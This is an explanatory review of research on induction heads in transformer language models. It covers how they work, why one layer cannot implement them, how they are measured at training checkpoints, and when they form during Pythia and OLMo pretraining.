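# Induction heads across language-model pretraining: when they form and whether the same heads keep the job

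## What is an induction head, and what can saved checkpoints show about it?

An induction head is a component of a transformer language model that continues repeated patterns. If a text has contained "A B" and A appears again, the head raises the probability that B comes next. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) worked out how these heads operate in two-layer models. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) reported them in language models of every size they examined, except those with only one layer. They also argued that induction heads supply much of a model's in-context learning, which is its ability to use earlier words to predict later ones better. They supported this in small models by removing heads and measuring how much in-context learning declined, but their evidence for large models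 was mostly correlational.

Induction heads form early in training, over a fairly short period. It is less clear whether the heads that first do the job still do it at the end. A finished model doesn't show when its induction heads formed or whether they replaced earlier ones, so researchers examine copies saved during training.

### How a transformer predicts the next token

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. At every position, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training loss measures the error in these predictions. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed, averaged over many positions and expressed in nats. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and assigning equal probability to every token in a vocabulary of 50,000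 gives a loss of 10.8. Each training step runs a batch of text through the model and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss.

The model has a vector of numbers, called the residual stream, for each position in the text. The vector starts as a representation of the token at that position. Each layer in turn reads from the vector and adds its result back in. A final matrix (the unembedding, or readout) then turns the vector into a score for every possible next token.

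A layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel and, usually, a block that processes each position separately. Only the heads move information from one position to another. A head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at each position up to and including it. The better a key matches the query, the more attention that position gets, and the attention weights add up to one. The head also computes a value vector at each position, averages these vectors using the attention weights, and adds a transformed version of the average to the current position's residual stream. Elhage and colleagues stress that a head's work therefore has two separable parts, where it attends and what it copies from there.

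### Two heads and a repeated name

When a text contains "Mrs Dursley" near the start and later reaches "Mrs" again, the model should favour "Dursley" as the next word. For simplicity, this example treats each word as one token, though real tokenizers often split a name like "Dursley" into pieces. The model needs two heads in different layers to make this prediction.

The first is a previous-token head. At each position, it attends to the previous position and copies information about that token into the residual stream. At "Dursley", it adds roughly the information that the previous token was "Mrs". This happens at the first "Mrs Dursley", before the name repeats.

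The induction head is in a later layer. At the second "Mrs", its query encodes the current token, "Mrs". Its keys come mainly from what the previous-token head wrote at each position, so the best match is the position whose *preceding* token was "Mrs". That position holds "Dursley". The induction head attends there and copies the token's identity, which raises the score of "Dursley" as the next token.

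An induction head has to attend to the token after the earlier match. If it matched "Mrs" with "Mrs", it would attend to the earlier "Mrs", but the answer is the next token. In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues analyzed, a single first-layer head provided this one-place shift for all the induction heads in the second layer. When the current token had not occurred before, those induction heads attended to the first token of the text and contributed almost nothing.

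Models that store position information in the residual stream can build the circuit a second way, using heads that do a kind of arithmetic on positions. Elhage and colleagues note that this method is not available with rotary position encoding, which the Pythia models discussed below use, so the previous-token head matters a good deal in Pythia. In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia, *When Do Attention Circuits Form* (Xu, 2026) tracks an induction head at L4H4 (layer 4, head 4, counting from zero) and a previous-token head at L3H5. The previous-token head is in an earlier layer, as the mechanism requires, although this alone does not prove that it feeds the induction head.

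The rule doesn't depend on what A and B are. Induction heads work even on sequences of randomly chosen tokens, where knowledge of English can't help, and Olsson and colleagues define them by this behaviour. The rule can also make predictions worse. When Olsson and colleagues tracked individual tokens in the opening of *Harry Potter*, the model became much better at predicting the repeated "The Dursleys" as its induction heads formed. It became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because both earlier instances of "Mrs" had been followed by "Dursley".

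Some of these heads do more than literal copying. In a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters, Olsson and colleagues found a head that passed the random-sequence test and also attended to the matching word in another language when the text contained a translation. But researchers can test only literal copying in the same way at every stage of training.

### Why one layer cannot do it

In a one-layer model, the key at "Dursley" can reflect only that token and its position, because no earlier head has copied in information about the token before it. The head at the second "Mrs" would have to set its attention to "Dursley" without any information that "Mrs" preceded it.

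A one-layer model can learn from its training data that certain triples of tokens go together, each made up of a token somewhere earlier in the text, the current token, and a likely next one. Elhage and colleagues call these triples skip-trigrams. If "Dursley" often follows "Mrs" in the training text, the model can learn to repeat "Dursley" after "Mrs" once the name has appeared. It cannot do this for a pair of tokens that never appeared together in training. The triples it does learn also interfere with one another. A head that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also promote "keep … in bay".

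Olsson and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the architecture. They gave each head a trainable setting that blends the key at each position with the key one position back:

new key at j = s × (key at j) + (1 − s) × (key at j − 1), with s between 0 and 1

This change builds the one-place shift into the model. With it, one-layer models, which otherwise never develop much in-context learning, did develop it, and models with two or more layers developed it earlier than usual. This is good evidence that one-layer models normally develop little in-context learning because they lack the shift.

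*One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proves that a one-layer transformer can solve the task on sequences of length n only if h × m × p grows at least in proportion to n, where h is the number of heads, m is the embedding dimension and p is the number of bits of numerical precision. A two-layer transformer can solve it with a fixed number of heads and a fixed embedding dimension, and its precision only has to grow with the logarithm of n.

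The argument uses a guessing game in which Alice holds k bits, Bob holds a number i, and Bob has to name Alice's i-th bit after a single message from her. Since Alice doesn't know which bit Bob wants, her message must be at least k bits long. The game can be written as a sequence in which Bob's symbols alternate with Alice's bits. Bob's symbols are all 0 except for a question mark just before the i-th bit, and the sequence ends with another question mark. The correct induction output at the end is the bit that followed the first question mark, which is the one Bob needs. In a one-layer model, each head's output at the final position is a weighted average over the sequence, and Alice can compute her share of that average without seeing Bob's symbols. She only has to send that share, which takes on the order of h × m × p bits. So if the model always gets the answer right, h × m × p can't be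 much smaller than k. The argument fails with a second layer, because a previous-token head can mix Bob's question mark into the position of Alice's bit before the second head computes its attention.

The bound is weak at realistic sizes. Even a layer with 8 heads, 256 dimensions and 16-bit numbers has a product of 32,768, far more than the 2,048 tokens in a Pythia training sequence, so the theorem does not rule out induction in such a layer. For actual language models, the stronger evidence is the experimental finding that one-layer models don't learn induction. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers are enough even for induction heads that match the last several tokens instead of just one.

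### What a series of checkpoints adds

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one point in training. Researchers can load and run it like any other model, so every test that works on the finished model also works on the model as it was at, say, step 1,000.

A head that shows no sign of induction at the end of training may never have done any, or it may have been one of the strongest induction heads early on and then stopped. An induction test on the final weights can't distinguish the two cases. Likewise, a strong induction head at the end may have formed early or late in training. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, note that most research on the internal mechanisms of language models examines a single snapshot, usually from the end of pretraining. When they followed several tasks across checkpoints, they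 found that the heads behind a task could change while the overall algorithm stayed the same.

One limit of checkpoints is that a model partway through a long run differs from one whose training was planned to end there. *EvoLM* (2025) compared snapshots taken 20 and 40 billion tokens into a 160-billion-token run with models given complete training runs of those lengths. The snapshots did consistently worse on general benchmarks and mathematics. A checkpoint is therefore good evidence of how its own run developed, but less reliable for judging what a shorter run would have produced.

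Another problem, especially at the earliest checkpoints, is that anything measured through a model's predictions depends on the readout, which is still being learned. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, give an example from Pythia 1B at step 1,000. After "The keys to the cabinet", the model prefers "is", but applying the readout from the end of training to the same internal state yields "are". They found that Pythia's readout reorganises most between about 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training, or roughly 1.1 to 3.3 billion tokens, which overlaps with the period when induction heads form. Attention patterns don't pass through the readout, so they are safer than the model's predictions for dating when induction heads form.

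### Which training runs have early enough checkpoints

Most of the evidence comes from Pythia (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023), a suite of models made for this kind of study. It has eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, with separate models at each size trained on a public text collection called the Pile and on a version with near-duplicates removed. Within each set, every size saw the same data in the same order, so a difference in timing between a small and a large model can't come from the text. The smallest model has 48 heads, Pythia 1B has 128, and the largest has 1,440.

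Each model has 154 public checkpoints. They cover step 0 (the untrained model), then steps 1, 2, 4 and so on, doubling up to 512, and then every 1,000th step from 1,000 to 143,000. All sizes use the same batch of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, so one step is always 2,097,152 tokens:

| Pythia step | Tokens seen |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 million |
| 64 | 134 million |
| 256 | 537 million |
| 512 | 1.07 billion |
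| 1,000 | 2.10 billion |
| 2,000 | 4.19 billion |
| 3,000 | 6.29 billion |
| 10,000 | 21.0 billion |
| 143,000 | 299.9 billion |

This schedule has no checkpoint between steps 512 and 1,000, when the model trains on just over a billion tokens, about as many as in all its training up to then. Published dates for the formation of induction heads fall in or near this gap. If a head shows no induction at step 512 and plenty at step 1,000, we can't tell from the public checkpoints when in those 488 steps it began. After step 1,000, the checkpoints are 2.1 billion tokens apart. The gaps are wider in studies that use only some of the checkpoints. For example, the steps that Xu lists for Pythia 1B jump from 512 to 3,000, or from 1.1 to 6.3 billion tokens.

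Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, considered Pythia the only available model family with early enough checkpoints. They ruled out OLMo, the open models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), because its first trained checkpoint came at 4 billion tokens by their count. Xu gives 2 billion for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo. Both figures are for a checkpoint at step 1,000, so the difference probably comes from batch size. Xu also uses OLMoE, a related model that routes each token through a few of its many "expert" sub-networks. Its earliest public checkpoint is at 20 billion tokens, so an induction head already present there could have formed at any earlier point in training.

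Newer releases help somewhat. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 has several checkpoints before step 1,000, and He and colleagues used those at steps 150, 600, 700, 850 and 900. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) lists step 928,646 as the last numbered one, and the main training stage covered about 3.9 trillion tokens, or roughly 4.2 million per step. That puts step 150 at about 0.6 billion tokens and step 600 at 2.5 billion. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) puts the first checkpoint at 1 billion, presumably because the file names give whole billions. OLMo 2 therefore has a checkpoint from before induction heads usually form, and several more between 2.5 and 4.2 billion tokens, where Pythia has only one, at the upper end (step 2,000).

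Ai2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training* is more useful for following induction heads just after they form than for watching them form. It has a checkpoint every 1,000 steps for the first 37,000 steps of training a 1-billion-parameter model. At 2.1 million tokens a step, the first checkpoint after the untrained model comes at 2.1 billion tokens, the same point as Pythia's step 1,000. The checkpoints come from a rerun that started from the official model's initial weights but did not produce an identical model, because large training runs are not perfectly reproducible. Anyone who tried to fill Pythia's gap by retraining the missing steps would presumably have the same problem, even though Biderman and colleagues released the code and the exact order of the data.

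| Suite | Earliest checkpoints after step 0 | Tokens seen | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 1, 2, 4 … 512, 1,000 | 2.1 million … 1.07 billion, 2.10 billion | Biderman and colleagues |
| OLMo 2 7B | 150, 600, 700, 850, 900, 1,000 (those used) | about 0.6, 2.5, 2.9, 3.6, 3.8 and 4.2 billion | He and colleagues |
| OLMo 2 1B, early-training rerun | 1,000, 2,000 | 2.1 and 4.2 billion | Ai2 |
| OLMo 1B (July 2024) | 1,000 | 2 billion | Xu |
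| TinyLlama | 5,000 | 10 billion | He and colleagues |
| OLMoE | 5,000 | 20 billion | Xu |
| SmolLM3 | 40,000 | 94 billion | He and colleagues |

Olmo 3, Ai2's later family, is less useful here than its earlier models because He and colleagues found no checkpoint between steps 0 and 1,000. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* also uses a run of the older and much smaller GPT-2 small, with checkpoints at steps 10, 50, 100, 150, 200, 500 and 1,000. *PolyPythias* (2025) repeats Pythia's training with different random seeds, adding 45 runs for a total of ten seeds at each of five model sizes.

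Researchers who need more frequent checkpoints than these suites offer have to train their own models, which in practice are small. Aoyama and colleagues trained models of 50 to 350 million parameters for 1 billion tokens each and saved 30 checkpoints per run, the first after only 250,000 tokens. These checkpoints are close enough together to track the formation of induction heads almost continuously, but each run ends after fewer tokens than Pythia has processed by step 512.

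## How is an induction head recognised at a checkpoint?

Researchers find induction heads by running a checkpoint on a sequence that repeats and measuring what each head does during the repeat. Olsson and colleagues require a head to do both prefix matching (attending to the token that followed the current one last time) and copying (raising that token's score). They found that heads do both to varying degrees, with one group far above chance, so any list of induction heads depends on a cut-off. This matters especially when comparing checkpoints, because a head that drifts from just above the cut-off to just below it will look as if it has stopped doing induction.

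The test uses random tokens because, on ordinary text, a head could pass by attending to any earlier word that would plausibly come next, even if the text had not repeated itself.

### Does the head attend to the right token?

The usual measure is the prefix-matching score. Take n random tokens, write them out twice, and number the positions from 1 to 2n. Position i in the second copy holds the same token as position i − n, so the token that followed it the first time is at position i − n + 1. The score is the head's average attention to that position:

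prefix-matching score = (1/n) × the sum, for i from n + 1 to 2n, of the attention from position i to position i − n + 1

Suppose n is 4 and the sequence is "fox jar ink owl fox jar ink owl". An invented head might attend like this during the second copy:

| Current position | Target position | Attention to the target |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (fox) | 2 (jar) | 0.80 |
| 6 (jar) | 3 (ink) | 0.90 |
| 7 (ink) | 4 (owl) | 0.70 |
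| 8 (owl) | 5 (fox) | 0.40 |

The score is (0.80 + 0.90 + 0.70 + 0.40) / 4 = 0.70. In the last row, the target is in the second copy because the word after the first "owl" is the second "fox". A duplicate-token head would attend from the second "fox" to the first "fox" and score close to zero.

A head that spread its attention evenly over all available positions would score 0.16 in this example, because there are so few of them. With 50 tokens written out twice, as Aoyama and colleagues normally do, it would score 0.014. A head can score high by chance when the context is very short, so Aoyama and colleagues simulated random attention for the models they trained on contexts of 4, 8 or 16 tokens. The cut-offs at the 1% level were 0.72, 0.35 and 0.16 respectively, and the researchers concluded that none of these models had formed induction heads.

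Test sequences vary between studies. Olsson and colleagues write out 25 random tokens four times, excluding the most and least common tokens, and average over 10 sequences. They also put a start-of-sequence token at the front, because without one some heads that do prefix matching on real text score unusually low. Their recipe describes the target as the token that *preceded* the earlier match, which is presumably a slip, since it contradicts their own definition. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) write out 50 tokens twice and average over 1,000 sequences.

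When the input contains four copies of a sequence, a head can have up to three correct targets, and its score depends on whether the attention to them is added or averaged. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) uses four copies of a 50-token sequence and reports that about 3% of the heads in Llama-3-8B score 0.3 or more, with some as high as 0.98. These scores must be sums, because an average over the targets could not get anywhere near 1. Scores are therefore hard to compare between studies, but they can still be compared across checkpoints within a study that uses the same method throughout.

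### Does it raise the right token's score?

Logit attribution measures the copying half of the definition. A logit is the score a model gives a possible next token before it turns the scores into probabilities. To find a head's own contribution to the logits, researchers pass its output straight through the readout:

contribution to the logits = x × W × U

Here x is the attention-weighted average of the head's value vectors, W is the matrix that writes it into the residual stream, and U is the unembedding. The calculation then subtracts the mean, keeps only the positive contributions, and compares the contribution for the correct token with those for the other tokens in the test sequence.

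This covers only the direct path from the head to the prediction. Aoyama and colleagues point out that it misses anything the head contributes through later layers. It also relies on the unembedding, which is still changing quickly in Pythia around the time induction heads form.

A third approach is to examine the weights. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) uses a copying score based on the eigenvalues of the matrix that maps an attended token to changes in the logits. Positive eigenvalues mean that attending to a token tends to raise that token's logit. The score is the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their absolute values, so an ideal copying head scores 1. Olsson and colleagues found that this score agreed well with their behavioural copying test in small attention-only models.

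Many studies use only the prefix-matching score. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* argues that heads with little relevance to induction often copy too, whereas a high prefix-matching score is specific to induction heads. Aoyama and colleagues found that the prefix-matching score and logit attribution were highly correlated, and they use only the prefix-matching score in their main results.

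### What does the whole model predict?

Two other measures ignore the individual heads and test whether the model as a whole can continue the repeated sequence:

associative-recall accuracy = the share of positions in the second copy where the model's top prediction is the right token

mean rank = the average place of the right token when the model's predictions are in order of probability

Aoyama and colleagues followed these alongside the head-level scores in a 125-million-parameter model. All four measures changed abruptly at about the same time, but accuracy rose slightly later than the rest because it counts only the cases where the right token ranks first. The right token might climb from 25,000th place to 300th as an induction head begins to form, and then to second. The mean rank would improve greatly, but accuracy would stay at zero. To bring the token to first place, the induction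 heads have to outweigh everything else in the model that favours a different token.

To date emergence from any of these curves, Aoyama and colleagues fit three straight segments to it, one each for the flat start, the steep rise and the plateau. The emergence point is where the first segment meets the second. Other studies use the steepest point of the curve or the first time it crosses a fixed value, and these can give quite different dates. For example, if a score stays at 0.02 until step 400 and then rises in a straight line to 0.80 at step 1,000, the three-segment method dates emergence to step 400, while a threshold of 0.5 dates it to about step 770.

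The choice of measure probably matters less for dating induction heads in Pythia. For each measure, Aoyama and colleagues fitted an equation that predicts the emergence point from batch size and context length. With Pythia's settings, the equations give about step 325 for mean rank, 410 for the prefix-matching score, 425 for logit attribution and 450 for accuracy. Pythia has no checkpoints between steps 256 and 512, so the public checkpoints can't confirm that order.

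The in-context learning score is broader still, because it uses ordinary text:

in-context learning score = average loss at token 50 − average loss at token 500

If a model's loss is 3.0 nats at token 50 and 2.6 at token 500, its score is 0.4. Olsson and colleagues subtract in the other order, so their scores become more negative as the model improves. They chose the two positions somewhat arbitrarily, but report that other choices lead to the same conclusions. Yin and Steinhardt use the positive version, which they call the "token-loss difference" because most researchers now use "in-context learning" to mean learning a task from a few examples in the prompt.

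Anything that helps a model use a longer context raises this score, including picking up the topic or the author's style. A sudden jump is therefore weak evidence of induction heads unless the head-level scores jump too. The score also doesn't measure how good the model is overall, since losses of 5.0 and 4.6 would give the same 0.4.

### How much attention is enough?

Xu uses a different test, with one repeat in a long sequence. Each of 2,000 test sequences has 256 tokens: random filler, the pair A B, more filler, and a second A. The measure is a ratio:

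induction selectivity = attention from the second A to B ÷ average attention from the second A to the other positions

A selectivity of 1 means B gets as much attention as the other positions do on average. Because a head's attention adds up to one, selectivity is mostly raw attention rescaled. If the average covers all 255 other positions, a head that puts a share p of its attention on B has a selectivity of 255 × p / (1 − p).

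Xu counts a head as part of the induction circuit if its selectivity is at least 50, which by this formula takes only about 16% of the head's attention. The highest selectivity in the finished Pythia 1B, 182, corresponds to about 42%. Selectivity also depends on sequence length. With 100 tokens instead of 256, the same 16% would give a selectivity of only about 19, so a threshold of 50 would be much stricter.

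To find out how high selectivity gets by chance, Xu replaced the real target with a randomly chosen position, 500 times at each of five Pythia 1B checkpoints. This gives a null distribution, meaning the values to expect when there is no induction to detect:

| Step | 99th percentile of the null | Null maximum | Highest real selectivity | Heads above the 99th percentile (of 128) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
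| 1,000 | 1.47 | 7.33 | 125 | 20 |
| 5,000 | 1.86 | 256 | 178 | 33 |
| 20,000 | 2.08 | 74.2 | 192 | 33 |
| 80,000 | 1.45 | 768 | 152 | 43 |
| 143,000 | 1.98 | 482 | 182 | 33 |

The 99th percentile of the null distribution stays between 1.45 and 2.08, so Xu can reasonably apply the same threshold at every checkpoint. The null maximum would not work as a threshold because it ranges from 7 to 768 and, at three of the five checkpoints, exceeds the selectivity of every real induction head. Some heads concentrate their attention on a single position, and Xu attributes the extreme values to the rare random draws that land on that position.

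The noise floor is a very low threshold. A head can reach a selectivity of 2 with less than 1% of its attention. Chance should put only one or two of the 128 heads above the 99th percentile, so most of the 33 heads above it at the end of training probably respond to the repeat. Many may respond only faintly, though. Xu's final induction circuit for the same model has three heads. The finished Pythia 1B therefore has between three and 33 induction heads, depending on the threshold.

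A head can do several things at once, so Xu includes every head whose induction selectivity is above the threshold in the induction circuit, whatever else it attends to. Xu also measures selectivity for other targets, such as the first token and the previous token. If each head were sorted only by its highest selectivity, a head that puts 70% of its attention on the first token and 20% on the induction target would count only as an attention sink. Many heads become sinks as training goes on, so sorting them this way could make induction heads seem to disappear.

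Xu had to run the early Pythia checkpoints in 32-bit precision because some baseline attention values were too small for the 16-bit format, which left the selectivity ratios undefined. The reason is unclear, since attention spread evenly over 256 positions is about 0.004 per position, well within the 16-bit range. But a ratio is undefined if its denominator rounds to zero, and 32-bit arithmetic makes that much less likely.

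### One head, the top few, or a total?

With a score for every head, researchers still have to decide how to summarise them, and some summaries hide changes in which heads do the work. Take three invented heads with these prefix-matching scores:

| | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Head P | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Head Q | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Head R | 0.02 | 0.80 |
| Best score | 0.80 | 0.80 |
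| Sum | 1.12 | 1.25 |

R replaces P as the main induction head between the two checkpoints, but the highest score stays the same and the sum changes only a little. With a threshold of 0.5, the set of induction heads changes from P alone to R alone.

Aoyama and colleagues report the best score, which suits their question of when a model first has an induction head. At each checkpoint, Tigges and colleagues search for the smallest circuit that preserves at least 80% of the model's performance on a task, add up the induction scores of its heads, and rescale the total across checkpoints. This total can rise because the heads got stronger or because the circuit gained more of them. It is also unreliable very early in training, because a circuit for a task that the model can't yet do doesn't mean much. To track individual heads over time, Tigges and colleagues plot the top five separately for the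 160-million-parameter Pythia.

Yin and Steinhardt take the top 2% of heads by score. This selects about one head in the smallest Pythia, two or three in Pythia 1B and 20 in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The method works well for comparing finished models of different sizes, but it is misleading on early checkpoints because it selects the same number of heads even from an untrained model.

### Comparing the heads at two checkpoints

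Studies of turnover compare the set of heads that passes the test early in training with the set that passes at the end. They use two measures that are easy to confuse:

recall = heads in both sets ÷ heads in the late set

Jaccard overlap = heads in both sets ÷ heads in either set

Suppose heads 1 to 8 pass early in training, and heads 1, 2, 3 and 9 pass at the end. Three of the four late heads had also passed early, so recall is 75%. But nine heads appear in at least one of the two sets, so the Jaccard overlap is only 3/9, or 0.33. Recall is higher because it doesn't count the five early heads that dropped out. Xu reports a similar gap in real models, with a recall of about two thirds within the first 2% of training and a Jaccard overlap of about one third.

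Different changes in the set of induction heads can give the same Jaccard overlap of 0.33. If the early and final sets each have six heads and share three, half the original heads have survived. If only head 1 passes early and heads 1, 2 and 3 pass at the end, no head has dropped out. To tell these cases apart, a study has to report how many heads joined the set and how many left it.

The overlap figures from Tigges and colleagues can't be compared directly with Xu's, which cover only the heads that pass the induction test. Tigges and colleagues compute Jaccard overlap for whole task circuits, which include attention heads of every kind and the blocks that process each position separately. In their main comparison, they also smooth the values over successive checkpoints.

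### What attention scores leave out

A head can attend to the right token without the model depending on it. Its output may be too small to matter, or other heads may supply the same information. To test for dependence, researchers ablate the head (remove its output) and measure what the model then does worse.

The result of an ablation depends on how it is done. Olsson and colleagues set a head's output to zero, but in their main results they keep every later head's attention pattern as it was in the intact model. This would hide most of a previous-token head's contribution to induction, because it contributes by affecting where the induction head attends. Yin and Steinhardt replace the output with its average over many prompts, which avoids feeding later layers unusual input. Xu sets the outputs of a group of heads to zero and compares the damage with that from removing the same number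 of random heads in the same layers.

A head's attention score can overstate or understate the effect of ablating (removing) it. In models with more than a billion parameters, Yin and Steinhardt found that removing the top induction heads hurt the learning of tasks from examples about as little as removing random heads, as long as they kept the function-vector heads, whose output carries a summary of the task. Xu found a head in OLMoE whose induction selectivity never rose above 1, yet removing it made the model worse at induction. Olsson and colleagues ran no ablations on their full-scale models, so their evidence for large models is mostly correlational.

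## When do induction heads appear, and what forms before them?

In Pythia, induction heads form after about 1 to 4 billion tokens, roughly the first 1% of the 300-billion-token training run. The change is steepest between steps 512 and 1,000, or 1.07 and 2.10 billion tokens. Researchers have reported formation as late as 23 billion tokens in other models, but the late figures mostly reflect which checkpoints they used and how many heads they required. A previous-token head seems to form slightly before the induction heads that depend on it.

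### What dates have researchers reported?

Olsson and colleagues dated the phase change to between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. In models with more than one layer, the in-context learning score was below 0.15 nats before that window and about 0.4 nats after it, and prefix-matching scores jumped at the same time. They saved their full-scale models, which ranged from 13 million to 13 billion parameters, only each time the number of training steps doubled. The snapshots nearest the window are at 1.07, 2.15 and 4.29 billion tokens, though the last comes later for the two largest models because their batches had grown by then. With gaps this wide, a start at 2.5 billion tokens would look the same as one at 2.2 billion.

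Olsson and colleagues also trained small models with one to six layers and saved them every 50 steps, or about every 50 million tokens. In those models they put the phase change at roughly 1 to 3 billion tokens. This estimate is more precise than their other one because about 40 snapshots fall within the window, instead of one or two.

Results from the Pythia models are mostly consistent with this. Tigges and colleagues used all the public checkpoints and found that induction heads emerged soon after 2 billion tokens in most models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Their circuit-based measure is less reliable for the very start of the rise. Yin and Steinhardt examined eight checkpoints in each of seven Pythia models, up to 6.9 billion parameters, and found that induction heads appeared around step 1,000 in all seven.

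*Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (Li, 2026) gives a more detailed record, following the 160-million- and 410-million-parameter Pythia models through 22 checkpoints. Until about 0.5 billion tokens, the heads looked just like heads with random weights. Induction formed between about 1 and 4 billion tokens, and the heads' weights then kept changing slowly for the rest of the run.

| Study | Models | Checkpoints near the event (billions of tokens) | Reported date (billions of tokens) |
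|---|---|---|---|
| Olsson and colleagues | Small models, 2 to 6 layers | Every 0.05 | 1 to 3 |
| Olsson and colleagues | Full-scale, 13M to 13B | 1.07, 2.15, 4.29 | 2.5 to 5 |
| Tigges and colleagues | Pythia 70M to 2.8B | 1.07, 2.10, 4.19 | Soon after 2 |
| Yin and Steinhardt | Pythia 70M to 6.9B | Eight in the whole run | About 2 |
| Li | Pythia 160M and 410M | 22 in the whole run, including 1.07 and 2.10 | 1 to 4 |
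| Xu | Pythia 1B | 1.07, 6.29 | About 6 |
| Xu | OLMo 1B | 2, 10, 23 | 10 to 23 |
| Xu | OLMoE | 20 (the first) | 20 or earlier |

Part of the spread comes from dating different moments of the same rise. The equation that Aoyama and colleagues fitted puts the emergence point, where the rise begins, at about step 390, or 0.82 billion tokens, for Pythia's settings. The first public checkpoint with a strong induction head is step 1,000, or 2.1 billion tokens.

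### Why are Xu's dates later?

Xu reports that induction appears at about 6 billion tokens in Pythia 1B. The main set of checkpoints behind this estimate jumps from step 512 (1.07 billion tokens) to step 3,000 (6.29 billion). In this set, Xu first finds heads above the threshold, an induction selectivity of 50, at step 3,000, where at least five pass it. The estimate is therefore an upper limit, since the heads could have formed anywhere in the 5.2 billion tokens between the two checkpoints.

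Xu's test of the noise floor narrows the range because it included step 1,000, where the highest selectivity in the model was already 125. In a 256-token sequence, a selectivity that high takes about a third of a head's attention. Pythia 1B therefore had a strong induction head by 2.1 billion tokens, like the other Pythia models. Xu suggests that finer checkpoints between steps 512 and 3,000 would help resolve the order of events, and those at steps 1,000 and 2,000 are already public.

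Some of Xu's token counts are also wrong, although this doesn't affect the date. Xu lists step 8 of Pythia at 8.4 million tokens and step 64 at 67 million, but at 2,097,152 tokens per step they should be 16.8 million and 134 million. The counts from step 256 onwards are correct. The token counts in Xu's record of a single head, L4H4, correspond to steps 1, 4, 16, 64, 256 and 512, so these are probably the early checkpoints Xu ran.

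For the 1-billion-parameter OLMo, when induction heads form depends on what counts as having them. Xu says that the function appears at about 10 billion tokens, but that at least three heads pass the threshold only at 23 billion. Three is a demanding requirement for this model, because its induction circuit has only three heads even at the end of training. Pythia 1B, by comparison, had five or more at the first checkpoint in the main set where any passed. OLMo could have had a single working induction head much earlier than 23 billion tokens.

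OLMo may have had an induction head by 2 billion tokens, the first checkpoint Xu used. In Xu's table, one of OLMo's three final heads already passes at 2 billion tokens, and two pass at 10 billion. But the same table shows one of Pythia 1B's final heads passing at 0.5 billion tokens, which conflicts with Xu's statement that induction first appears in that model at about 6 billion. At least one of the two must be wrong, so the early OLMo entry is weak evidence. It is safer to conclude that OLMo had an induction head by 10 billion tokens.

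None of Xu's results shows that induction heads form later in the OLMo models than in Pythia. OLMoE provides little evidence either way, because at least five of its heads already pass the threshold at its first public checkpoint, after 20 billion tokens.

### Do larger models form them sooner?

Model size seems to have little effect on when induction heads form. Aoyama and colleagues tried to predict the emergence point from batch size, context length and model size, and only model size had no statistically significant effect. Their models ranged from 50 million to about 7 billion parameters. They trained those up to 350 million themselves and used Pythia for the larger ones.

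A non-significant effect can still be real, especially with checkpoints this far apart. If one Pythia model started forming induction heads at step 550 and another at step 950, both would first show strong heads at step 1,000. The same applies to the full-scale models that Olsson and colleagues studied, whose snapshots are a factor of two apart. It is fair to conclude that a thousandfold increase in parameters changes the point in training when induction heads form by no more than about a factor of two. If that point followed a power law in model size, the exponent would be between about −0.1 and 0.1, since 1,000^0.1 is about 2.

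In Li's data, the main previous-token head scored 0.37 at step 512 in both the 160-million- and the 410-million-parameter model, and 0.95 in both by step 1,000. The head was still forming at step 512 and its score was rising steeply, so the two scores would probably have differed if the larger model had been much faster or slower. This is only one pair of models, but it is the best evidence that the timing is nearly identical.

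All the Pythia models also saw the same text in the same order, as did the models that Olsson and colleagues trained on a given dataset. The text could therefore be part of the reason induction heads form at the same point in training across models. But Olsson and colleagues trained another set of small models only on books and saw the phase change develop in the same way, so a particular stretch of the original text is unlikely to have caused it.

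Other kinds of heads also form at similar points in training across model sizes. Tigges and colleagues studied name-mover heads, which help complete sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" by copying "Mary". These heads appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens in all the models that learned the task. Above a certain size, larger models did not learn the task faster. The 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models learned it about as fast as the 160-million-parameter model, and more slowly than the sizes in between. Tigges and colleagues suggest that there may be a limit to how fast the necessary heads can form, regardless of model size.

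Tigges and colleagues also suggest a possible reason for the shared schedule, though they did not test it. If models learn the most frequently useful things first, models trained on the same data should learn them in the same order and at similar times. This would fit induction heads, which are useful wherever text repeats itself.

The number of tokens it takes for induction heads to form depends on batch size and context length, so the agreed figure of a few billion isn't universal. Aoyama and colleagues cite earlier work in which the heads formed after as few as 64 million tokens.

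### Which comes first, the previous-token head or the induction head?

An induction head depends on a previous-token head, so one would expect the previous-token head to form first or at the same time. Li's checkpoints fit this expectation.

At step 256, the heads in Li's two models still behaved like random ones. By step 512, the head that later became the main previous-token head put roughly 37% of its attention on the preceding token (a score of 0.37). Li reports that attention to the preceding token jumped first, and that induction followed within the same 1-to-4-billion-token window, as did the models' ability to predict the second copy of a random sequence better than the first.

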